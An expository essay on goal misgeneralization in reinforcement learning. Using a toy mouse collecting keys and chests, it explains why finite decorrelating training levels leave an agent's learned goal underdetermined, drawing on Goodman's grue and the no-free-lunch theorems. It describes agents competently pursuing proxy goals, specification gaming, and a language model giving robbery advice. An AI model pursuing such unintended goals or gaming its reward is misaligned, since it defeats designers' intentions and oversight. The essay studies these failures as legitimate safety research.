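# Why finite sets of decorrelating environments leave the learned goal underdetermined

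## Decorrelating environments and the habit they are meant to remove

In goal misgeneralization, an agent does well throughout training but competently pursues a different goal in situations that training did not include, even though its reward correctly expressed what its designers wanted. The usual explanation is that two objectives were correlated in training, so an agent pursuing either one earned much the same reward. Designers therefore add decorrelating environments, or counterexamples, in which the two objectives require different behavior and pursuing the wrong one earns less reward. They can add only finitely many, and it is not obvious how much these can determine about the goal the agent learns.

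### Agents, rewards and levels

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation and acts, and a reward function chosen by the designers returns a number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns situations into actions. In current systems a neural network computes the policy, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Later rewards usually count for less because a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay.

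Designers commonly train agents on many environments that share the same rules but differ in layout. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls each environment, such as a single maze, a level. The intended goal is the objective the designers want the agent to pursue, and a proxy is any other objective that earns high reward in training.

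Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of the failure. They say it occurs when an agent in a changed environment still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different reward. They trained an agent on levels of the platform game CoinRun where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

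Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, do not count an agent that merely breaks down as a case of goal misgeneralization, because their definition requires that the agent still have the abilities the intended goal calls for. For example, they exclude an agent that got stuck near the top of the map when they flipped the image it received. The definition does not require the agent to have an inner representation of a goal, only to behave as if it were pursuing one.

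### A mouse that collects keys

Take a mouse in a maze with keys and chests. Walking onto a key picks it up. Walking onto a chest with a key in hand opens the chest and uses up that key. The mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens and nothing for anything else, and an attempt ends after a fixed number of steps. It can see the whole maze and the keys it holds. The intended goal is to open as many chests as possible, as soon as possible, and the reward expresses exactly that. (Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a game of this kind; here it serves only as a story.)

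The training levels have twice as many chests as keys, so every key can open a chest, and the mouse can hardly do better than to fetch all the keys and open chests as it passes them. After enough training, it goes from key to key in any maze. This is a habit, a learned course of action that once served the goal and that the mouse now carries out without checking whether it still does. The matching proxy is "collect every key, and open chests on the way". The proxy includes opening chests because a mouse that cared for keys and ignored chests would have earned no reward, and training would have changed it.

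The mouse gets no reward for keys, so its attraction to them needs explaining. An untrained mouse wanders, occasionally touching a key and later bumping into a chest, which gives it a reward of 1. The learning algorithm must then determine which of the many earlier steps to credit. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) describes this as the long-standing difficulty of associating actions with their long-term consequences.

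One common solution trains a second network, the critic, to forecast how much discounted reward is still to come from a situation *s*. Call the forecast V(*s*). The algorithm can then rate a step from *s* to *s′* that brings reward *r* by the quantity

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the reward received plus the change in the outlook. Suppose γ is 0.95. Early in training the forecast for a mouse standing beside a key might be 0.2, because such a mouse often wanders off, and 0.5 once it holds the key. Picking up the key brings no reward at all, yet the step's rating is 0 + 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.275. A positive rating makes the action more likely in similar situations. Steps towards a key then gain in the same way, since they lead to situations with a better forecast, and the pull of the key spreads outwards through the maze.

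Up to this point the mouse pursues keys as a means of opening chests, and the forecast is accurate. But a key is valuable only if there is a chest left to open, and in training there always is. A network that checks for a remaining chest and one that simply rates keys highly make the same forecasts and earn the same reward on every training level, so the training data can't distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal in many cases, because they can depend on simpler features or bring reward more often.

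Psychologists call a similar effect in animals conditioned reinforcement. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews an experiment that John Parkinson's group published in 2005. Rats first learned that a visual cue preceded sugar water. The experimenters then devalued the sugar water by giving it together with lithium chloride, which made the rats associate it with sickness. The rats still kept pressing a lever whose only effect was to show them the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself and was no longer a means of getting food.

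The parallel with a network is loose, because a network's weights may make key-collecting moves likely even if nothing inside it amounts to valuing keys. But the difference may not matter much for predicting where the mouse will go next.

### Levels with plentiful keys

The natural correction is to train the mouse where keys are no longer scarce, such as in a maze with three chests and ten keys. Out of habit, the mouse goes to all ten keys, although seven are useless. If the detour delays a chest from step 10 to step 40, the discounted value of that chest drops from about 0.60 to about 0.13, and the attempt may end before the mouse gets there. Once the critic has learned from such levels, it forecasts less reward after a step towards a fourth key, so that step gets a negative rating and becomes less likely.

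Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a stricter version of the idea. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of the maze, so "go to the corner" can stand in for "go to the cheese". They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level can never penalize a policy that pursues the proxy optimally. A level distinguishes the two goals by a margin C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return attainable under the true goal. Moving the cheese out of the corner produces a distinguishing level.

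The correction works in some cases. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and where shields gave protection but no reward. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so shields were worth having. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields when it could have been gathering apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200. But the researchers tested the correction on the same kind of situation they had added, so the result doesn't show how the longer training affected behavior in other kinds of situations.

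### When the reward itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the reward is also correct on the new levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues make that assumption explicitly. Suppose the designers had given the mouse half a point for every key, hoping to speed up learning. Ten keys would then be worth up to 5 points, and three chests only 3. The reward would favour collecting all the keys, and training on more levels with plentiful keys would reinforce that behaviour. This problem is called reward misspecification, and an agent's exploitation of it is called specification gaming.

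*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much harm a small error of this type can cause. The faulty reward function in the paper is (1 − β)r + βV, where *r* is the true reward and V is the value of a state, meaning the future reward it leads to. Any β above zero rewards the agent for means as well as ends. In the paper's example, an agent must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 to reach a goal worth a large amount M, then wait a long time before it can try again. If the faulty function credits the intermediate state with as little as M/20, the agent maximizes that function by staying there forever. Its true reward then averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

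Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by how an agent that behaves in an unintended way scores on its training reward. An agent with a misspecified reward still scores highly, while one whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly once the situation changes. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by the feedback, which is incorrect in misspecification but correct and compatible with several goals in misgeneralization.

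Outside toy problems, the test can be hard to apply. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Shah and colleagues considered whether this was goal misgeneralization, with the model having learned to "be informative" instead of to "be helpful and harmless". They left the question open because OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, and the labellers might have preferred the harmful answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur together, since designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the agent may then generalize badly from it.

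### Three mice with the same training record

Suppose the reward is right. The designers add mazes with ten keys and three chests each, and train the mouse until it does well on every level, old and new. Two details will matter: the old mazes have brown walls while the added ones happen to have grey walls, and the mouse has always started with no keys.

The mouse may now have the intended goal. It compares the keys it holds with the chests still closed and fetches only the keys it can use.

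It may instead have a narrower proxy, the old one revised just enough to fit the new levels, such as "pick up one key for each chest in the maze." This rule is right in the added mazes, where it means three keys. It is also right in the old mazes, because chests outnumber keys there and it means every key.

The mouse may instead have a context-gated habit, where the gate is a test for the colour of the walls. It takes only the keys it needs when the walls are grey, but still collects every key when they are brown. The habit doesn't hurt its performance in the old mazes, because every key there is useful.

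Suppose the mouse is in an untried maze with brown walls, three chests and ten keys, and it starts with three keys. The table gives the number of keys it picks up.

| What the mouse has learned | Old levels (3 keys, 6 chests, brown) | Added levels (10 keys, 3 chests, grey) | Untried level (10 keys, 3 chests, brown, 3 keys in hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Narrower proxy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
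| Context-gated habit | 3 | 3 | 10 |

A mouse with the intended goal walks straight to the chests. A mouse with the narrower proxy fetches three keys it doesn't need, then opens the chests. A mouse with the gated habit makes the full tour, as it would have before the correction. A designer who checked the repair only in grey mazes would never see the gated habit's full tour.

Some evidence suggests that what an agent learns early can outlast later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze and then a second one, for three million steps each, alongside 12 agents that trained on a single shape. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in combinations outside their training. The agents trained on two shapes still preferred features of the first object, even where the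 second object did not share them. However, the second stage rewarded a new target without penalizing pursuit of the old one, whereas levels with plentiful keys do penalize it. The result therefore makes it more plausible that a habit could survive later training, but does not show that it would survive training that corrects it.

Good performance on all the added levels does not determine how a policy will behave on levels never tried. Shah and colleagues describe the general situation as one in which two settings of a network's weights both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which of them training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the learner's inductive bias, which is its tendency to reach one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. The three mice have identical scores on every training level, so the designers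 cannot tell from the scores alone which mouse they have. They could penalize both faults by adding the untried maze to the training set, but they would first have to think of it, and other policies may fit the enlarged set just as well.

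## What each counterexample rules out and what always survives

The three mice are one instance of a general construction, which works for almost any level that training leaves out.

### Patching a policy

Let E be the finite set of training levels, and let J*ₑ*(π) be the average discounted reward that a policy π earns on a level *e* in E. A policy survives training if no other policy earns more on any level in E. The surviving policies form what learning theorists call the version space, V(E). The intended policy is in V(E) because the reward is correct.

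When the designers add a counterexample *e*, the set shrinks to

V(E ∪ {e}) = V(E) ∩ V({e}).

The new level removes only the policies that fall short on it. For example, adding a maze with ten keys and three chests to E removes "collect every key". Any surviving policy that handles this maze well remains, whatever it would do elsewhere.

Suppose a policy π survives, and *d* is an untried level whose situations never occur in the levels of E. A second policy π′ can copy π everywhere except in *d*, where it can do anything, such as tour all the keys, walk in circles, or stand still. Since training never presents a situation from *d*, π′ takes the same actions as π on every training level and earns the same reward, so it survives too. The designers can settle what happens in *d* by adding it to E, but the same construction then works on the next untried level, as long as there are more possible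 levels than training levels.

The argument requires that the agent can tell *d* from the training levels and that the network can compute the patched policy. A colour-blind mouse, for example, can't behave differently in a brown maze and an otherwise identical grey one. The argument doesn't require perfect training. If the designers accept any policy within a small margin of the best, even more policies survive.

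Patches can also go undetected inside the training levels. A well-trained mouse never enters certain dead ends, so its training reward doesn't depend on what it would do inside them.

Except where they choose between equally good actions, any two surviving policies differ only in situations that they never reach in training. The gated habit is therefore a patched version of the intended policy and vice versa, and nothing in the construction makes either one the original.

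### A reward for every policy

Goals are as underdetermined as policies. In the standard theory, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, every reward function has at least one optimal policy. The converse also holds. Given any patched policy π′ that picks one action in each situation, define

R′(s, a) = 1 if a = π′(s), and 0 otherwise.

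The reward R′ gives the agent 1 for each step on which it does what π′ would do. The policy π′ therefore receives the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal for R′ in every level, including those not tried.

R′ has nothing to do with chests, but a reward much closer to the designers' own can also fit the training data. Suppose R″ equals the true reward, except that it pays an extra half point for each key in brown-walled mazes where keys outnumber chests. Training has never included such a maze, so every reward the agent has received fits R″ as well as it fits the true reward. The designers know which formula they wrote, but training adjusts the network using only the numbers that the formula produced, and R″ would have produced the same numbers.

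Researchers met this problem earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that infinitely many reward functions may fit any policy observed in a fixed environment. Part of this ambiguity arises because doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and a constant reward makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh call this part representational unidentifiability and consider it unavoidable.

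Amin and Singh call it experimental unidentifiability when the observed behaviour is optimal for two rewards and so can't tell them apart. The true reward and R″ form such a pair. Langosco and colleagues trace goal misgeneralization to this kind of ambiguity, because the agent meets the situations that would separate the two rewards only after training. Amin and Singh show that the ambiguity is avoidable, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove for one class of problems that behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

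Amin and Singh study a form of inverse reinforcement learning that assumes the agent already has a reward and acts optimally for it. We can't assume this of a trained network, which makes the ambiguity worse. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a result about inferring human goals, according to which a person's policy has no unique decomposition and "any reward function is possible". Similarly, a mouse that visits all ten keys may want keys, or it may want chests and plan badly.

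### Whether a contrived reward is a goal

One could object that the patching argument shows only that policies are underdetermined. If every policy is optimal for some reward, then being optimal for one can't be what makes an agent goal-directed. A mouse that walks in circles in one untried maze acts optimally under the R′ written to match its behavior, but nobody would call circling its goal.

Langosco and colleagues offer a test that bears on this. They compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes through an environment. On one explanation the policy is an agent pursuing some reward R, and on the other it is a device, meaning a fixed rule with no goal. Each explanation averages over its candidates, weighted by a prior η that expresses how plausible each candidate was beforehand:

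p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over rewards R,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices d.

The policy counts as goal-directed if the agent explanation gives its paths a higher probability on average than the device explanation does. One experiment used a small grid, where the candidate rewards were "reach this square" for each accessible square. For a policy that walked to where the goal had been in training, the negative logarithm of the path's probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Lower numbers mean a better fit, so the test classed this policy as an agent. For a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, so the test classed it as a device.

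Such a comparison would give R′ no advantage under any reasonable prior. Writing down R′ requires first writing down π′, so the claim that the mouse pursues R′ predicts nothing that the rule π′ doesn't already predict. R″, however, has a short description, "open chests, and in brown mazes with plentiful keys collect the keys too", and it predicts that the mouse will find a way around a wall it has never met in order to reach a key. R″ is odd, but it deserves to be called a goal about as much as "open chests" does.

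So in some patches the policy breaks down, and in others it competently pursues an unintended goal. The patching argument guarantees that both kinds exist among the surviving policies. How a patch is classified depends on the prior over rewards, and Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. A designer worried that the mouse will make the full tour in brown mazes may not care much how the patch is classified, since the behavior is the same either way.

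### Counting the survivors

Suppose five yes/no features describe a level: whether keys are plentiful, the floor is red, the maze is large, enemies are present, and the lights are off. That gives 2⁵ = 32 types of level. Levels with plentiful keys have ten keys and three chests, while the others have five keys and ten chests. For simplicity, the policy consists of one choice: when the mouse holds three keys and has opened no chests, it either stops collecting keys or continues. The intended goal requires it to stop in the 16 types with plentiful keys and continue in the other 16.

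A policy is now a list of 32 choices, and there are 2³² = 4,294,967,296 such lists. Training on one type of level fixes only the entry for that type. After training on twelve types, twenty entries are free and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies survive. Twenty of these differ from the intended policy in a single type of level. On any untrained type, half the survivors stop and half keep going, so counting them gives the designers no hint about what their mouse will do there.

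Each further type of level added to training halves the number of policies that fit. To get down to one policy, the designers have to train on all 32 types, which leaves no new types to generalize to. With twenty features instead of five, there would be 1,048,576 types, and training on a million of them would still leave 48,576 untested types and 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ policies that fit the training.

Now suppose the mouse can only follow rules of the form "stop if all of these conditions hold, otherwise keep collecting", where each condition concerns one feature. Logicians call such a list of conditions a conjunction. A rule can require each of the five features to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which gives 3⁵ = 243 rules. Adding a rule that never stops brings the total to 244.

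Three well-chosen levels are enough to identify the right rule. The designers begin with a level that has plentiful keys, a red floor, a large maze, enemies and darkness. The mouse should stop there, so any rule that requires one of these features to be absent fails, and 32 rules remain. The second level also has plentiful keys but is opposite in everything else. The mouse should stop there too, so any rule that requires a red floor, a large maze, enemies or darkness fails. Only "stop if keys are plentiful" and "always stop" are left, and a third level, with scarce keys, eliminates "always stop".

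| Training levels so far | Unrestricted policies left | Conjunctions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,294,967,296 | 244 |
| Plentiful keys, all other features present | 2,147,483,648 | 32 |
| Plentiful keys, all other features absent | 1,073,741,824 | 2 |
| Scarce keys | 536,870,912 | 1 |

Both columns use the same three levels, which leave 2²⁹ policies without the restriction and one with it. The restriction causes this difference by allowing a result in one type of level to count against a rule's behaviour in other types.

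The choice of levels matters when policies are restricted to conjunctions. Suppose the designers train on the eight types with plentiful keys and a red floor, and on four types with scarce keys and a floor of another colour. These twelve levels leave three conjunctions: stop if keys are plentiful, stop if the floor is red, and stop if both hold. The rule that requires both is a context-gated habit, because the mouse keeps collecting plentiful keys on any floor that isn't red. Three well-chosen levels would leave fewer conjunctions than these twelve do. For unrestricted policies, the choice doesn't affect the count, since any twelve types leave 2²⁰ policies.

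Restricting the mouse to conjunctions can exclude the correct rule. If an extra hazard meant that the mouse should stop when keys are plentiful or when the lights are off, a mouse limited to conjunctions could never learn that rule. The restriction also excludes some gated habits that the three well-chosen levels do not, such as "stop if keys are plentiful, except in large mazes with the lights on". A neural network has no explicit restriction against such policies, only an inductive bias that may make them unlikely without making them impossible.

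### Untested features and untested combinations

In the three well-chosen levels, every feature takes both of its values, but 29 of the 32 combinations never occur. Restricting the goal to conjunctions determines how it applies to these untested combinations, because a conjunction can't treat a red floor differently in large mazes and small ones.

Varying the other features doesn't help with untested features, which have the same value in every training level. Suppose the lights are always on. Then "stop if keys are plentiful" and "stop if keys are plentiful and the lights are on" give the same answer in every training level, even if the designers train on all 16 types. If *k* features never vary, 2*ᵏ* conjunctions (1,024 for ten features) survive even the most thorough training on everything else, because a rule can require or ignore each constant feature.

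Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places in a maze. Because colour and shape always went together in training, the agent could have learned to go to yellow things, to lines, or only to yellow lines. At test time they gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (*n* = 102), excluding occasions when it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Position couldn't explain the preference, because both objects appeared at random places. The network's inductive bias favoured colour over shape.

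The two gaps need different remedies. If the policies are conjunctions, then once somebody thinks of the lights, one dark maze with plentiful keys eliminates the rule that requires the lights to be on. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, on the explanatory website Arbital, tells the story of a classifier that was meant to detect tanks in photographs but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Someone who notices both possibilities in the labelled pictures can ask for new pictures that distinguish them, but this method works only for alternatives that somebody notices.

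A complete list of the features isn't enough if some combinations are untested. Each new yes/no feature doubles the number of combinations, so the designers can't test them all and must rely on something that lets them extend results from tested combinations to untested ones.

### Emeralds, green and grue

The date is a feature that no training set tests. An agent learns only from events before its deployment, so a rule that changes on the day of deployment fits the training data perfectly. The philosopher Nelson Goodman based his new riddle of induction on this fact in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954).

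Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. This seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defines a new word, "grue", using a future time *t*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, so the same evidence seems to support equally the claim that all emeralds are grue, which implies that emeralds first examined after *t* will be blue. No emerald has to change colour, because the two claims differ only about emeralds that nobody examines before *t*. One can define endlessly many similar words, each leading to a different prediction.

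The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but this doesn't show that the word is artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that the definition of "green" also mentions a time in a language where "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words. "Bleen" means examined before *t* and blue, or else not so examined and green. A thing is then green if it is grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not so examined. That language and ours mirror each other exactly, so no criterion of grammar or meaning can show that "green" is the proper word for predictions.

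The same translation works for the mouse. Let "reep" mean to take only the needed keys where the walls are grey and every key where they are brown, and let "koop" mean the reverse. The gated habit is then to reep everywhere. The intended policy becomes "reep where the walls are grey and koop where they are brown", so it now looks like the gated one. Whether a policy has one rule or two depends on the vocabulary used to describe it.

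Goodman's answer was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it, or words that apply to the same things, in many more past predictions. This describes how people choose but doesn't prove that they choose correctly. Luigi Scorzato stresses that Goodman was asking why some statements count as legitimate conjectures when others have equal support from the data. Goodman wasn't asking for a justification of beliefs about the future, and he accepted that nobody has one.

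For trained agents, the riddle shows that neither the training record nor the grammatical form of a rule selects the intended goal. It doesn't show that a network is as likely to learn the grue-like rule as the intended one. Goodman's two languages are symmetrical, but a particular network's fixed architecture, pixel format and training procedure make some distinctions easier for it to learn than others, and we can find out which by experiment. The network may also have no access to the date. A mouse that sees only the maze can't follow a rule that switches at *t* unless something in the maze indicates the time, but it can see the colour of the walls.

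The gated habit also differs from Goodman's case in that designers can test any particular gate of that kind today, for example by building a brown maze with plentiful keys. In Goodman's case, nobody can examine an emerald from after *t* until that time arrives.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert reached a related conclusion by counting. His no-free-lunch theorems concern supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples with correct labels. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes/no features describe a bowl (its temperature, colour and smell), so there are eight kinds of bowl, and each is either tasty or not. A learner has tasted six kinds, which leaves four possible truths about the other two. Whatever the learner predicts for them,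 it is right about both in one case, right about one in two cases, and wrong about both in one case. If the four cases are equally likely, every learner has an expected error of exactly one half on the two untasted kinds.

Wolpert's theorem extends this to any finite number of features and to labels that involve chance. If all learning situations carry equal weight, every algorithm has an expected error of one half on examples outside its training data. Cross-validation, which chooses the method that does best on data held back from training, is then no better on average than choosing the method that does worst on that data.

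Applied to the mouse, the theorem would imply that every learner gets ten of the twenty untrained types of level right on average. That average gives equal weight to each of the 1,048,576 possible correct answers that fit the twelve trained types. But the designers have only one answer in mind, which is that the mouse should stop when keys are plentiful, in all twenty untrained types. The theorem holds the learner fixed and varies the correct answer, whereas in goal misgeneralization the correct answer is fixed and several learned policies are possible. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a trained agent has a one-half chance of acting as intended in a new level, or a one-in-a-million chance of having learned the intended policy. Either conclusion needs an assumption about how often learners arrive at each policy that fits the training, which a count of those policies doesn't provide.

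The theorem also concerns predictions that are either right or wrong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it may not hold for other measures of error, so it may not apply to a mouse's reward, which varies by degree.

The main criticism, however, is of the equal weights. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, past examples carry no information about new ones, so learning is impossible by assumption. Wolpert replied that other weightings could favour one algorithm as easily as its rival, so anyone who prefers an algorithm has to show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must himself justify the equal weights and has not done so.

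They defend a weaker statement that doesn't need equal weights. Every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Each must therefore have an inductive bias that suits some situations and not others. This weaker statement also applies to the mouse. Whatever training procedure the designers use, there is some intended goal that it would miss after training on E but that a procedure with a different bias would find.

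Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take as input both the data and a model, which is an explicit set of candidate rules. Learning theory can then guarantee good performance relative to the model. The 244 conjunctions are such a model. "Choose a conjunction that fits the data" is a sound method for anyone with reason to think the right rule is a conjunction, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't count against it.

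Wolpert expressed the general relation as a formula, which he revisited in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). An algorithm's performance depends on how well two lists of numbers match, each with one entry for every possible target rule. Roughly, one list gives the probability that each rule is the true one, and the other describes how the algorithm's guesses fare against that rule. For the mouse, only one rule has a nonzero probability, because the designers have one intention. Performance therefore depends on how strongly the learner is biased towards that rule.

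Neural networks do have a somewhat general bias towards simple answers. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that produces a given output. Almost no random labelling can be produced by a program much shorter than itself, whereas the labels in real datasets compress well. They found that the language model GPT-3 assigned higher probability to number sequences that short expressions generate, as did language models with random, untrained weights. They also converted tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs, which still showed a bias towards the correct labels over random ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*,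 had already argued on theoretical grounds that one universal bias towards compressible answers is enough for all structured problems.

Such a bias would eliminate most of the mouse's surviving policies. There are only 2,047 binary strings of ten bits or fewer, so in any fixed code at most 2,047 of the 1,048,576 surviving policies can have a description that short. Most of the others make choices that follow no pattern.

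Goldblum and colleagues study whether there are problems on which a learner generalizes poorly. They distinguish this from a trained model's failure on test samples unlike its training data, which is the failure a mouse risks in a maze with an untested combination of features. The rules that worry the designers are also short, since each of the three conjunctions that survive the twelve badly chosen types of level fits on one line.

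## How a proxy narrows under correction

Designers usually discover a surviving proxy by watching the agent fail. They add levels like the one it failed on, train again, and hope the agent's learned goal is now closer to the intended one. What the agent learns from the new levels depends on where in them it loses reward.

### Where the penalty falls

In a maze with ten keys and three chests, the key-collecting mouse loses reward only from the fourth key onwards, so training discourages only taking those extra keys. The old mazes are still in the training set, and in them taking every key still leads to reward.

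The network must now stop at three keys in the new mazes and take every key in the old ones. It could do this by checking whether a chest is left for the next key, as the designers want. But any other test that separates the new situations from the old ones, such as counting the keys in view, earns the same reward and leaves the mouse with a narrower proxy.

### Three rounds with the mouse

To count the mouse's errors, suppose the keys lie in one room and the chests in another, with a one-way door between them. The mouse can see both rooms, and its only choice is how many keys to take before it goes through the door. It should take as many keys as there are chests, or all the keys if there are more chests than keys. The original mazes have three to five keys and twice as many chests.

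The designers first add mazes with ten keys and three chests. "Take every key" fails there, but "take three keys if more than five are in view, and otherwise take every key" fits both the old and new mazes. A maze with four keys and two chests exposes the revised rule, because the mouse takes all four keys. After the designers add that maze, the mouse might match the number of keys it takes to the number of chests only where there are at most three chests. A maze with ten keys and six chests exposes this rule, and the next rule may be the same with a limit of six chests.

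The last column of the table counts errors over all 144 combinations of one to twelve keys with one to twelve chests.

| Rule the mouse follows | Level that exposes it | Keys taken there | Keys needed there | Combinations handled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take every key | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10 | 3 | 66 |
| Take every key, or only three if more than five are in view | 4 keys, 2 chests | 4 | 2 | 87 |
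| With at most three chests, take one key per chest; otherwise take every key | 10 keys, 6 chests | 10 | 6 | 36 |
| With at most six chests, take one key per chest; otherwise take every key | 12 keys, 8 chests | 12 | 8 | 15 |

Each rule fits all the levels in its round as well as the intended goal does. The mouse doesn't have to pass through these stages and could learn the intended goal in the first round. But the first correction can make the mouse worse overall. For example, the original habit was right in a maze with ten keys and twelve chests, where the revised rule leaves nine chests shut.

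*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, gives a similar list for an agent that researchers actually trained, which collected apples and shields in Shah and colleagues' grid. Training began with five monsters, so "collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples" and "collect exactly five shields, then apples" might do similarly well. A level with eight monsters would reveal whether the agent had learned the second goal.

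The post also describes another experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which an agent's rule gained a condition during training. The agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it chopped regardless of how many remained, and later only when there were more than six. That threshold suits the world in which the agent learned it, but a world with a different regrowth rate might need another number.

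### Why a correction can stay local

A mathematical model by Brown and Young suggests why training might add an exception and leave the rest of a proxy in place. They fitted it to the preferences of agents trained to reach coloured shapes in mazes. In the model, each colour and shape has a weight, and the value of an object is the sum of the weights of its features. Training on a goal object changes the weights until that object reaches a target value T. If all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, the new weights are

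w′ = w + ((T − φ·w) / ‖φ‖²) φ,

where *w* lists the old weights and φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for every other feature. This is the smallest change that gives the object the value T, and it leaves the weights of absent features alone.

Suppose the target value T is 2 and all weights start at zero. Training on a red ring gives red and ring a weight of 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, red already supplies half the target, so red rises to 1.5 and cross only to 0.5, while ring stays at 1. The red ring now has a value of 2.5, compared with 2 for the red cross the agent just learned to reach. This matches the trained agents' lasting preference for features of their first object. In those agents, a feature shared by both goals also limited the value that the new feature gained.

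The full model, which allows for differences between features, has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of those trained in two. But a variant that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not fully capture the effects of order.

Brown and Young never penalized an old goal, so applying their rule to the mouse is only an illustration. In it, each key has up to three features. The first, with weight *k*, is being a key. The second, with weight *u*, is that a chest is still free for it. The third, with weight *x*, is that the mouse already holds three keys in a maze with more than five. A mouse with the old habit starts at *k* = 1 and *u* = *x* = 0, and it takes any key whose value is positive.

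In the old mazes every key has a free chest, so training holds *k* + *u* at 1. In the added mazes the fourth key has no free chest and should have a negative value, say *k* + *x* = −1. The nearest weights that meet both conditions are *k* = 1/3, *u* = 2/3 and *x* = −4/3. With four keys and two chests, the mouse still values the third key at 1/3 and takes it. With ten keys and six chests, it values the fourth key at 1/3 + 2/3 − 4/3 = −1/3 and stops, although it needs three more. These are the errors of the second rule in the table. The mouse makes them even though its network has the right feature, because the correction also changed the weight of a feature that happened to be present.

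### Moving the coin and the cheese

In two of their experiments, Langosco and colleagues corrected a proxy to varying degrees. The first used CoinRun, where agents earned points only for reaching the coin, which was worth 10 points and ended the level. They trained several agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of its training levels, and tested them all on levels with randomly placed coins.

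Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the agents' tendency to run past it, and larger shares reduced that tendency further. Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Even the agents trained without displaced coins reached the coin more often than that, so they were not wholly indifferent to it.

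Success on randomly placed coins rules out "go right" as the corrected agent's goal, but not every other proxy for the coin. The coin looked the same in every level and no other object resembled it, so "go to anything of that colour" would have earned the same reward. In a maze test, the same researchers found an agent that followed a target's colour when the target's colour and shape appeared on separate objects.

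In the second experiment, a mouse searched a maze for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner in the test and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Mice trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the mice kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

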